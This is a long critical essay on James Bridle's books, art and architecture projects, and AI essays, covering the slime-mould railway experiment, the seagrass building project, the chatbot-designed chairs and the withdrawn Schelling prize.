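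People can also fail to act when they have the facts. Google's Eric Schmidt claimed in 2013 that smartphones would have prevented the Rwandan genocide, because somebody would have leaked the plans and somebody would have reacted. Bridle replies that several governments already had satellite pictures and intercepted broadcasts, and cites a report that blames "political, moral, and imaginative weaknesses, not informational ones". This is the book's best argument, but it also counts against Bridle's earlier work *Dronestagram*, which was based on the assumption that seeing a place would make people care about it. Bridle had doubts about that assumption by 2015.

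Bridle wants literacy, meaning the ability to ask where a system came from, whom it serves and how it connects to others, and to act without fully understanding it. Learning to code isn't enough. Resilience's *Beyond Computational Thinking* (2019) quotes Bridle's comparison with plumbing: someone who can fit a sink still doesn't know about water tables, ageing pipes or the politics of who gets water. The comparison is good, though it understates the value of practical skill, which at least makes people harder to fool about the things they work on.

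### The tanks in the forest

The chapter on AI in *New Dark Age* opens with a story. The US Army takes a hundred photographs of tanks hidden in a forest and a hundred of the same forest without tanks. It trains a neural network on half of each set, and the network then sorts the other half perfectly. In the field, it does no better than chance. The photographs with tanks were all taken on a sunny morning and the others on a cloudy afternoon, so the network had learned to recognise good weather.

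Bridle calls the story "probably apocryphal" and takes from it that AI will always be "ultimately inscrutable" to us. Powell, reviewing a later edition in *James Bridle, 'New Dark Age'*, retells the story as a real Army failure.

In fact the story supports the opposite conclusion, because the investigators found out what the network had learned. Their test misled them at first because the photographs they held back had the same weather as the ones they trained on, so a network that detected only sunshine was bound to pass. Testing it on photographs of tanks on a cloudy day would have exposed the mistake.

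*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) describes a real experiment much like it. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They then hid different parts of a picture to see which ones changed the answer, and found that the snow did. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue before they saw this result, and 25 did afterwards.

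Methods like this explain single answers, not everything inside a network, so Bridle is right that nobody fully understands the large ones. But "ultimately" is a prediction. Bridle gives another argument for it in an extract in Harper's Magazine (2018), where they describe how Google's translation network maps language in more dimensions than anyone can picture, and add, "Our inability to visualize is also an inability to understand." This argument is weak, because mathematicians routinely prove things about spaces they can't picture.

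One of the book's forecasts has also failed. According to The White Review, the book predicted that blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) would use as much electricity as the United States by the end of 2019. Bitcoin, by far the largest, used roughly 2% of that. The forecast extended a steep curve, which is a fairly clear example of computational thinking.

The White Review was still favourable. Its reviewer found the research impressive and liked that readers could join the argument without technical knowledge, but warned that well-informed readers would find no revelations. The blogger Bryan Alexander was more critical, complaining, according to Read Write Respond's *Clouds and networks*, that Bridle dismisses geoengineering and new materials in less than a sentence and cites nothing.

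In an otherwise admiring review of *New Dark Age*, Harris (2019) rejects Bridle's hope that people and machines might cooperate. He argues that the economy largely determines what technology does, so under present conditions companies and states will use it to watch and control the people with the least power. Harris suspects that Bridle partly agrees, and the book's chapters on Amazon and finance suggest that Bridle does.

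Bridle made the same argument to a wider public in newspapers and on the radio. Bridle's Guardian essays of 2018 and 2019 include "Rise of the Machines", "The Right to Understand" and a piece on air pollution and intelligence. The BBC Radio 4 series *New Ways of Seeing* (2019) updated John Berger's 1972 television series *Ways of Seeing*, changing the subject from paintings and advertisements to "the network", Bridle's term for the internet and everything it connects.

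### Ways of Being

In *Ways of Being* (2022), Bridle draws a more optimistic conclusion from the strangeness of AI. Bridle argues that if a machine can be intelligent in a way unlike ours, other things can be too, and that animals and plants have been intelligent for much longer than machines.

Bridle treats intelligence as embodied, or dependent on a creature's body. Gibbons, for instance, used to fail a test that required them to pull in food using a string on the floor. In 1967 the researcher Benjamin Beck hung the strings at shoulder height, and the gibbons solved it. Their long fingers suit branches but are bad at picking things up from a flat surface, so the earlier tests had mostly measured how well gibbons could use their hands on the floor. Bridle also treats intelligence as relational, something that happens between a creature and its surroundings, so nobody can measure it properly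 by taking the creature out of them.

By this standard, corporate AI copies one narrow kind of human intelligence, which competes and extracts. The book opens in Epirus, in north-western Greece, where prospectors were using AI to look for oil. This example seems to confuse what a system can do with what its owner wants. The same ability to find patterns could be used to count birds, and Bridle has said elsewhere that the threat lies in how people implement AI.

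### A slime mould and the Tokyo railways

The book's most famous example is a slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow single-celled organism with no brain. In an experiment published in Science in 2010, Atsushi Tero and colleagues arranged oat flakes on a dish like the cities around Tokyo and put the mould where Tokyo would be. They used bright light, which the mould avoids, to represent mountains and coast. The mould spread over the whole dish, found the food, and withdrew until only a network of tubes remained. The network resembled the real railway in total length and in how directly it joined the cities, though the railway was somewhat more resilient to losing a link.

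Tero's team also modelled how the mould might do this. Let *D* be how easily a tube carries fluid and *Q* the flow through it. Then *D* changes at the rate

*f*(|*Q*|) − *D*

where *f* increases with the flow. A tube with plenty of flow widens, and one with little shrinks. If two equally wide tubes join the same two oat flakes, the shorter one carries more fluid, so it widens and then carries more still. The longer one may wither or survive as a spare route, depending on the model's settings.

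This supports Bridle's claim that something without a brain can solve a problem that people find hard. It doesn't show that the mould plans or knows anything about railways. The researchers chose the problem, placed the cities and decided what counted as a good answer. Whether the result is intelligence depends mostly on the definition, and Bridle's is broad enough to include it.

The evidence for the "wood wide web" is weaker. The phrase dates from 1997, when Suzanne Simard and colleagues reported in Nature that isotope-labelled carbon had passed between birch and Douglas fir seedlings, apparently through fungi linking their roots. Popular accounts later described mother trees feeding their young and warning them of danger. In 2023, the year after Bridle's book, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field studies. They found too little evidence that such networks are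 widespread in forests or that they help seedlings, and no field evidence that trees favour their offspring. Jones had worked on the 1997 experiment. Fungi do connect some trees, but the forest is a doubtful example of cooperation.

### Other machines and other politics

Bridle's alternative to corporate AI begins with "non-binary" machines, which don't reduce the world to ones and zeros. One is the MONIAC, which the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949 to model the British economy. Coloured water runs through tanks that represent savings, taxes and so on, and someone who opens a valve can watch the effect spread. It's a lovely machine and much easier to follow than a spreadsheet. But Phillips still decided which tanks to include and how to connect them, so using water doesn't make a model's omissions any easier to see.

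Another proposal is to add more randomness. An ordinary program can't produce randomness by arithmetic alone. The mathematician John von Neumann used a method that squares a four-digit number and keeps the middle four digits. For example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227, and the next step gives 3215. The digits look random, but anyone who knows the starting number can work out the rest. Von Neumann joked that people who made random digits this way were "in a state of sin". Bridle borrowed the phrase for *A State of Sin* (2018), an installation whose devices draw random numbers from their physical surroundings.

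This matters to Bridle because it makes a machine depend on the world outside it. It also has a political use. The ancient Athenians chose jurors and many officials by lot, using a slotted stone device, and Bridle had already recommended their example in a Guardian essay on Brexit in December 2018. A lottery is hard to corrupt with bribes and doesn't favour people who are good at campaigning. The two ideas are only loosely linked, though, because von Neumann's arithmetic would also work for picking a jury if nobody knew the starting number.

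Bridle's last proposal is solidarity with other species. Bridle wants politics and law to make room for the more-than-human world, which covers animals, plants and ecosystems as well as people, without first requiring its members to prove that they resemble us. Dropping that requirement is important because intelligence is a poor basis for rights. An animal of little intelligence can still suffer, and a slime mould's skill at forming networks doesn't justify giving it a vote. Representation would be the hard part, because people would have to speak for a river or a forest and would disagree about what was good for it.

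Reviewers were enthusiastic about the book. The Economist called it "an admirable contribution to the dawning interspecies age", in one of the many reviews that Bridle reprints, and Kirkus found its case for nonhuman reason "remarkably compelling". Harris's objection to *New Dark Age* also applies here, since a better idea of intelligence won't change much by itself if the economy determines what machines are for.

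## Building, ecological art and essays on AI, 2022 to 2026

Bridle moved to Greece in 2015 with their partner, the artist Navine G. Dossos, about seven years before *Ways of Being* came out. They told Prospect that it was somewhere they could be "more deeply, directly involved in things". According to *Benchma(r)king* (Bridle, 2026), they lived in Athens for five years before moving to the nearby island of Aegina in about 2020, although Prospect places them on an island for the whole seven years.

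During lockdown, Bridle and their partner constructed a building, both to live in and as practice for a larger house. Bridle was new to carpentry. The couple followed a method that the German-British architect Walter Segal developed between the 1950s and the 1970s for people who had never used tools. Segal spaced simple timber frames to fit the board sizes sold in shops, so the builder had little cutting to do. Bridle saw self-building as a continuation of their work on computers, because both were meant to give people more control over things they depend on.

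### A windmill, lemons and solar panels

Bridle turned the leftover wood into a windmill of a type still found on the Lasithi plateau in Crete. Its sails drive an electric motor in reverse, as a dynamo, and on a windy day on Aegina it charged a mobile phone. Bridle showed it in Berlin in spring 2022 with other objects that they called "works that do work" (Bridle, 2022, *Signs of Life*). In *Windmill 03 (for Walter Segal)*, Bridle (2022) describes the machine as an opportunity for education and environmental recovery.

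*Aegina Battery*, in the same exhibition, uses 72 Greek lemons to light one tiny LED. Each lemon contains a piece of zinc and a piece of copper. The zinc dissolves in the lemon's acid and releases electrons, which flow through a wire to the copper. One lemon supplies a little under a volt. Bridle arranged the lemons in twelve panels of six, which can be wired in parallel for about 6 volts, or in series for about 60 volts but less current.

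Bridle called the lemons solar batteries that released the power of the Greek sun in Germany. This is chemically wrong, because the energy comes mainly from the zinc, which gained it when it was refined in a smelter. The lemon only supplies acid. Bridle acknowledges that the Argentine artist Victor Grippo had used potatoes in 1972.

Bridle engraved each of the five solar panels with a radiolarian, a microscopic sea creature that builds an elaborate skeleton from silica. Decorating a panel normally blocks light, but Bridle found research showing that very fine engraving can make a panel work better. Grooves about the size of a wavelength of light redirect light that would otherwise bounce off, so more of it reaches the cells.

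Bridle's engravings do not raise the solar panels' output, though a visitor could easily think so, because the text by Nome Gallery mentions this research straight after it describes the engraved panels. Bridle had no equipment for engraving at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and claims only that the pictures did not reduce the panels' efficiency. That is still useful, since many people dislike how solar panels look. Bridle also admitted to doubts about putting such things in a gallery, where there is no wind and not much sun.

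### Vessel

Bridle and Dossos founded the collective Vessel on Aegina in 2022. Its motto is "learning to build, and building to learn". Its members include architects, filmmakers and curators, who share working space and run workshops. Dossos told Ex_posure's *Navine g. Dossos, Vessel, The Only Flowering Plant in the Ocean* (2025) that they wanted to work locally, and in a less extractive way than the art world was used to.

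SUPER KIOSK, which opened at the Thessaloniki Biennial in February 2023, put this into practice. Bridle and Dossos built it with architecture students from the city's university, entirely from reclaimed wood. Unlike the windmill in Berlin, it stood outdoors, in a museum courtyard, where it could work. It collected rainwater and used solar energy to purify it and make Greek mountain tea, which visitors drank from handmade cups. Bridle (2023), in *SUPER KIOSK and other news*, names Segal among the kiosk's inspirations.

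Vessel's largest project so far is about seagrass. *Posidonia oceanica* grows in meadows around Aegina, stores carbon and shelters other species, and storms wash its dead leaves onto the beaches. People around the Mediterranean used to insulate their roofs with the dried leaves. Vessel did the same in a building finished in 2022. In *Help send Seagrass to the Venice Biennial*, Bridle (2024) calls seagrass a "wonder material" that resists fire, repels pests and costs nothing. The appeal also describes *Posidonia* as the only flowering plant in the ocean, but that is true only of seagrasses as a group, which includes dozens of species, several of them in the Mediterranean.

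The architect Carlo Ratti invited Vessel to show the project at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, which he curated. The Biennale offered no money, so Bridle and Dossos asked the public for at least €20,000. They also received grants from two Greek foundations and a donation from the artist Hito Steyerl. *The Only Flowering Plant in the Ocean* ran from May to November.

The exhibit took its form from the glassmakers of Murano, who once shipped their glass packed in seagrass from the Venetian lagoon. Vessel dug clay on Aegina, made more than a hundred pots, painted them with the life cycle of seagrass, and sent them to Venice packed in local seagrass and recycled crates. The packing was as much a part of the exhibit as the pots, and everything was to go back to the island afterwards. Samples of building material lay beside the pots. Dossos (2025) explains in *Venice Biennale of Architecture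 & Olympians* that Vessel had mixed seagrass with clay, lime or cement to make insulation and structural parts.

Apollo's *The Venice Architecture Biennale is branching out* (2025) described the project as packaging and listed it among "intriguing experiments with new materials", although the material is very old. La Biennale di Venezia's *The Only Flowering Plant in the Ocean* (2025) presents it mainly as a building material.

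Two of the workshops Bridle and Dossos planned are in tension, which neither of them discusses. One teaches that seagrass on a beach holds the sand in place, so people shouldn't clear it away as dirt. The other encourages people to collect it for roofs. Collecting enough for a few houses probably does no harm, but if the idea caught on, somebody would have to decide how much to leave on the beach.

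### Essays on AI

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bridle responded in March 2023 with "The Stupidity of AI", a Guardian essay taken from their afterword to a new edition of *New Dark Age*. They described how AI companies had trained their models on other people's writing and pictures, then charged for the results. In a passage they also reprinted in their newsletter, Bridle concluded that intelligence "is a poor thing when it is imagined by corporations". They also argued that ChatGPT had learned how language is supposed to sound but had no relation to reality, and that it was dangerous to believe it was knowledgeable.

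A second Guardian article, in spring 2024, was about labour. In some Amazon shops, customers could pick up their groceries and leave while cameras and sensors worked out the bill. The news site The Information had reported that about a thousand people in India were checking the footage and had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mostly labelled video to improve the system. In the extract sent to subscribers, Bridle calls this "the fake robot trick": a company hides people's work behind an icon, which makes the work look worthless, and keeps the difference in pay. Bridle argues that Jeff Bezos's fortune comes from hidden labour, not from his skill as a programmer.

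Bridle is right that the trick lowers the standing of the people behind the icon, but it is too simple an explanation of Bezos's fortune. Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers are paid little even though they are not very well hidden.

Bridle's next major essay on AI, "AI was built on human intelligence. Nature has more to teach", appeared in July 2026 in an unlikely venue, *The Humanist Review of AI*. The essay's title restates the argument of *Ways of Being*. Microsoft AI pays for the magazine, according to *The Humanist Review of AI #1* by magCulture, a London magazine shop. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is the magazine's publisher, and Anabelle Nicoud edits it. On his own site, Suleyman describes the company's mission as creating "humanist superintelligence for everyone".

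Bridle thus wrote for one of the corporations whose idea of intelligence they had called poor. The first issue of The Humanist Review, *People & Technology* (2026), also features the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who wrote about what children can do and AI can't. Another contributor is Nick Cave, whose novel Bridle had helped turn into an iPhone app in 2009. magCulture found the magazine more nuanced than the promotion of AI it said a sceptic would expect.

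Bridle remained as critical after the commission. That October, in *Benchma(r)king*, they wrote that AI was not a technological breakthrough but an "overwhelming accumulation of power and data in the hands of a few companies", and that both had been stolen from everyone. Neural networks had been around for decades, including when Bridle studied them, but the internet had since made far more text, pictures and processing available.

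This is about half right. Scale mattered enormously, but the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, was a new idea in 2017, and recent models also learn by trying problems and getting rewarded for correct answers, much as Bridle's matchboxes did.

The claim that chatbots have no relation to reality has held up less well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published the proof both in ordinary form and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier, in May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood since 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). A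 system that only produced plausible sentences could not do this, because a single false step invalidates a proof.

Bridle's argument about ownership doesn't depend on the machines being stupid, and is arguably stronger if they aren't. If the models were trained on everybody's work, the more they can do, the more that work was worth. "Stolen" is a debatable word for copying, which leaves the original in place, but the question of who should benefit has become more pressing since 2023.

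A narrower version of the claim about ability is harder to dismiss. Unlike a proof, which someone can check at a desk, a chair has to hold a person, and Bridle tested this one themselves.

### Chairs designed by chatbots

At the end of 2023 Dossos became seriously ill, and the family returned to Athens for her treatment. Bridle needed to keep busy, and had a few tools, some scrap wood and a flat with a narrow balcony. Bridle had been wondering what AI would be like as a carpenter's mate that did the sums, made interesting suggestions, and left the enjoyable work to the carpenter. They were most impressed by computers' ability to optimise, as when a program redesigns a metal bracket into a strange-looking shape that does the same job at a third of the weight.

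In March 2024 Bridle gave ChatGPT a list of the wood on the balcony, with every measurement in millimetres. They said that they had a saw, a drill, screws and glue, and asked for step-by-step instructions for a chair that used as little of the wood as possible. After some discussion of the backrest they had a plan:

- The seat was a piece of plywood 480 by 400 millimetres and only 4 millimetres thick, with planks underneath to support it.
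- Two beams cut to about 450 millimetres made the front legs.
- Two longer beams made the back legs and continued upwards to hold a pine panel, the backrest.
- Pieces of dowel braced the legs.

Bridle followed this as literally as they could, but had to decide where the twelve screws went. The seat creaked and sagged but held, and Bridle thought it might be more comfortable than a stiff one. The chair looked oddly large next to one from IKEA. In *AI Chair 1.0*, Bridle (2024) judged it the work of "someone who has read a lot about chairs, but has never sat in one".

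Bridle was fairly pleased with the result, because they would have used thicker wood themselves and wasted some. They compared the process to Google's Optometrist Algorithm, which proposes settings for fusion experiments and has physicists choose the more promising ones, as a patient tells an optician which lens is clearer. When Bridle asked ChatGPT for something wilder, though, the design was impossible to make and, they thought, not very interesting.

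For the second chair, that April, Bridle first tried two small models on their own second-hand laptop. These offered more privacy and independence from big companies, but they produced only a few words a minute, mixed up the materials and got the measurements wrong. Bridle could not build either design. Bridle then turned to the French company Mistral's chatbot, which suggested front legs 600 millimetres long and back legs of 650, a seat made from the same thin plywood, and armrests whose position was not very clear.

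Nothing in this plan attached the seat to the legs. When Bridle pointed that out, the chatbot suggested cleats, small blocks fixed to the back legs for the seat to rest on. Bridle added some to the front as well, and used the armrests to brace the front of the chair to the back. The seat also overhung the front legs, as planned, and cracked as soon as Bridle sat down, so they put a beam underneath. The seat was too high for Bridle's feet to reach the floor, though they are 182 centimetres tall.

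Bridle (2024), in *AI Chair 1.1*, nevertheless preferred this chair and found it closer to a designer's chair than ChatGPT's. Most of what they liked was their own carpentry, including the armrests that double as braces, which they would never have thought of without a bad plan to fix.

The remark about never having sat in a chair explains less than it seems to. ChatGPT's chair had front legs of about the normal height, which anyone can find in a book. Mistral's were too long because the model failed to use information that was presumably in its training data, not because it lacked a body. The thin seat is better evidence for Bridle's view, although both models were following Bridle's request to use as little wood as possible.

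Bridle called the experiment benchmarking, partly for the pun. *Benchma(r)king* goes back to the origin of the word. In 1840 a surveyor cut a horizontal line into a church wall in Liverpool to hold an iron bracket for a measuring rod. Anyone who came later could set up a rod at exactly the same height. Bridle likes that such marks were meant to connect places rather than rank them.

By that standard the chairs are not a benchmark yet, because the two models had different wood to work with. ChatGPT had five thick beams to choose from, while Mistral, whose turn came after Bridle had built the first chair, had one. Both chairs also date from spring 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the chairs are poor evidence of what a model could design in late 2026. Giving the original list of wood to a current model would be an easy way to find out. Bridle's list of works includes an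 *AI Chair (Instructions)* from 2025.

The British designer Ross Lovegrove also used AI to make a chair. Dezeen's *Ross Lovegrove co-creates chair with Google AI trained to emulate his style* describes how Google DeepMind trained a model on his sketches and generated hundreds of variations. The team chose one and printed it in metal on an industrial printer. Lovegrove's model generated the chair's appearance, whereas Bridle's produced a cutting list for the wood on a balcony. Some of Bridle's readers remarked that this was the opposite of generative AI. Bridle added that their chair, too, relied on the stolen labour of everyone who had ever put something on the internet.

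### The Schelling prize

In June 2024 the Schelling Architecture Foundation, in Karlsruhe, unanimously chose Bridle for its €10,000 prize for architectural theory. In October Bridle and about 6,000 other authors signed an open letter pledging to boycott Israeli cultural institutions. On 17 November, three days before the ceremony, the foundation told Bridle that it would not give them the prize.

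The foundation said that Bridle's signature directly conflicted with the responsibility Germany's history gave the foundation. It said it respected Bridle's right to their opinion and did not accuse them of antisemitism, but would not support or be associated with a call for "the cultural isolation of Israel". It later added that a one-sided boycott amounts to refusing dialogue, and that peace must grow from friendships between Israelis and Palestinians, according to Walfisz in *German architecture prize rescinded over artist signing Israel boycott letter*.

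The committee also cited a recent German parliament resolution on protecting Jewish life, according to ArtReview's *James Bridle loses German architecture award over Israeli cultural boycott*. The resolution opposes public funding for projects that spread antisemitism or call for a boycott of Israel. It isn't binding, so the foundation didn't have to follow it.

Bridle told the Guardian that the decision was "an accusation of antisemitism, which is abhorrent", though the foundation was not prepared to say so outright. Bridle found this especially abhorrent given the foundation's history. Erich Schelling, the architect it is named after, belonged to the SA, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, from 1933 to 1945 and to the Nazi Party from 1937.

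In a longer reply, which the blog post *Hysterical Obedience* (2024) quotes from ArtReview, Bridle wrote that the far right and the denial of genocide were advancing everywhere, not only in Germany. Bridle said they were signing Strike Germany, a campaign that asks artists to withhold their work from German cultural institutions. They reasoned that if calling for cultural change in Israel was illegal in Germany, then Germany needed cultural change too.

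Each side described the other's position as broader than its wording. The letter's signatories refused to work with Israeli institutions "without interrogating their relationship to apartheid and displacement", so they could still work with an institution that passed this scrutiny. But they also accused Israeli cultural institutions in general of having helped for decades to disguise the oppression of Palestinians, so the foundation's phrase is not an unreasonable summary. The foundation could sincerely reject a boycott without thinking Bridle antisemitic, and it twice denied thinking so. It then made the denial harder to believe by relying on a resolution about antisemitism. Bridle's word "illegal" is too strong for a resolution without legal force, though the resolution clearly had some effect, since Bridle lost a prize because of it.

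The ceremony went ahead without them. Bauwelt (2024) described it as half over before it began. The day before, Bridle and Dossos had sent out their appeal for the seagrass project, seeking twice the amount of the lost prize.

### A carpenter with a book to finish

Bridle's short biography now reads "writer, artist, and carpenter", while others still have "technologist" in place of "carpenter". Bridle lists their main concerns as self-built housing, community energy, water management and creative ecological practices. They still give many talks. In 2026 they spoke in Delft, Brussels, Istanbul and Copenhagen, at several events in Athens, and in September in Bergen, under the title "A Machine as Complex as the World Itself". Bridle's schedule also listed a conference in Tokyo that month and another in Athens in October.

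A recent post on Bridle's blog, "Actually Existing Solarpunk", is named after a kind of science fiction about green and hopeful futures, and is about "the tech we already have to hand". Bridle started the New Aesthetic in 2011 with much the same impatience, tired of waiting for jetpacks. The biography lists their next book, about learning to build in uncertain times, as forthcoming, but gives no title or date.
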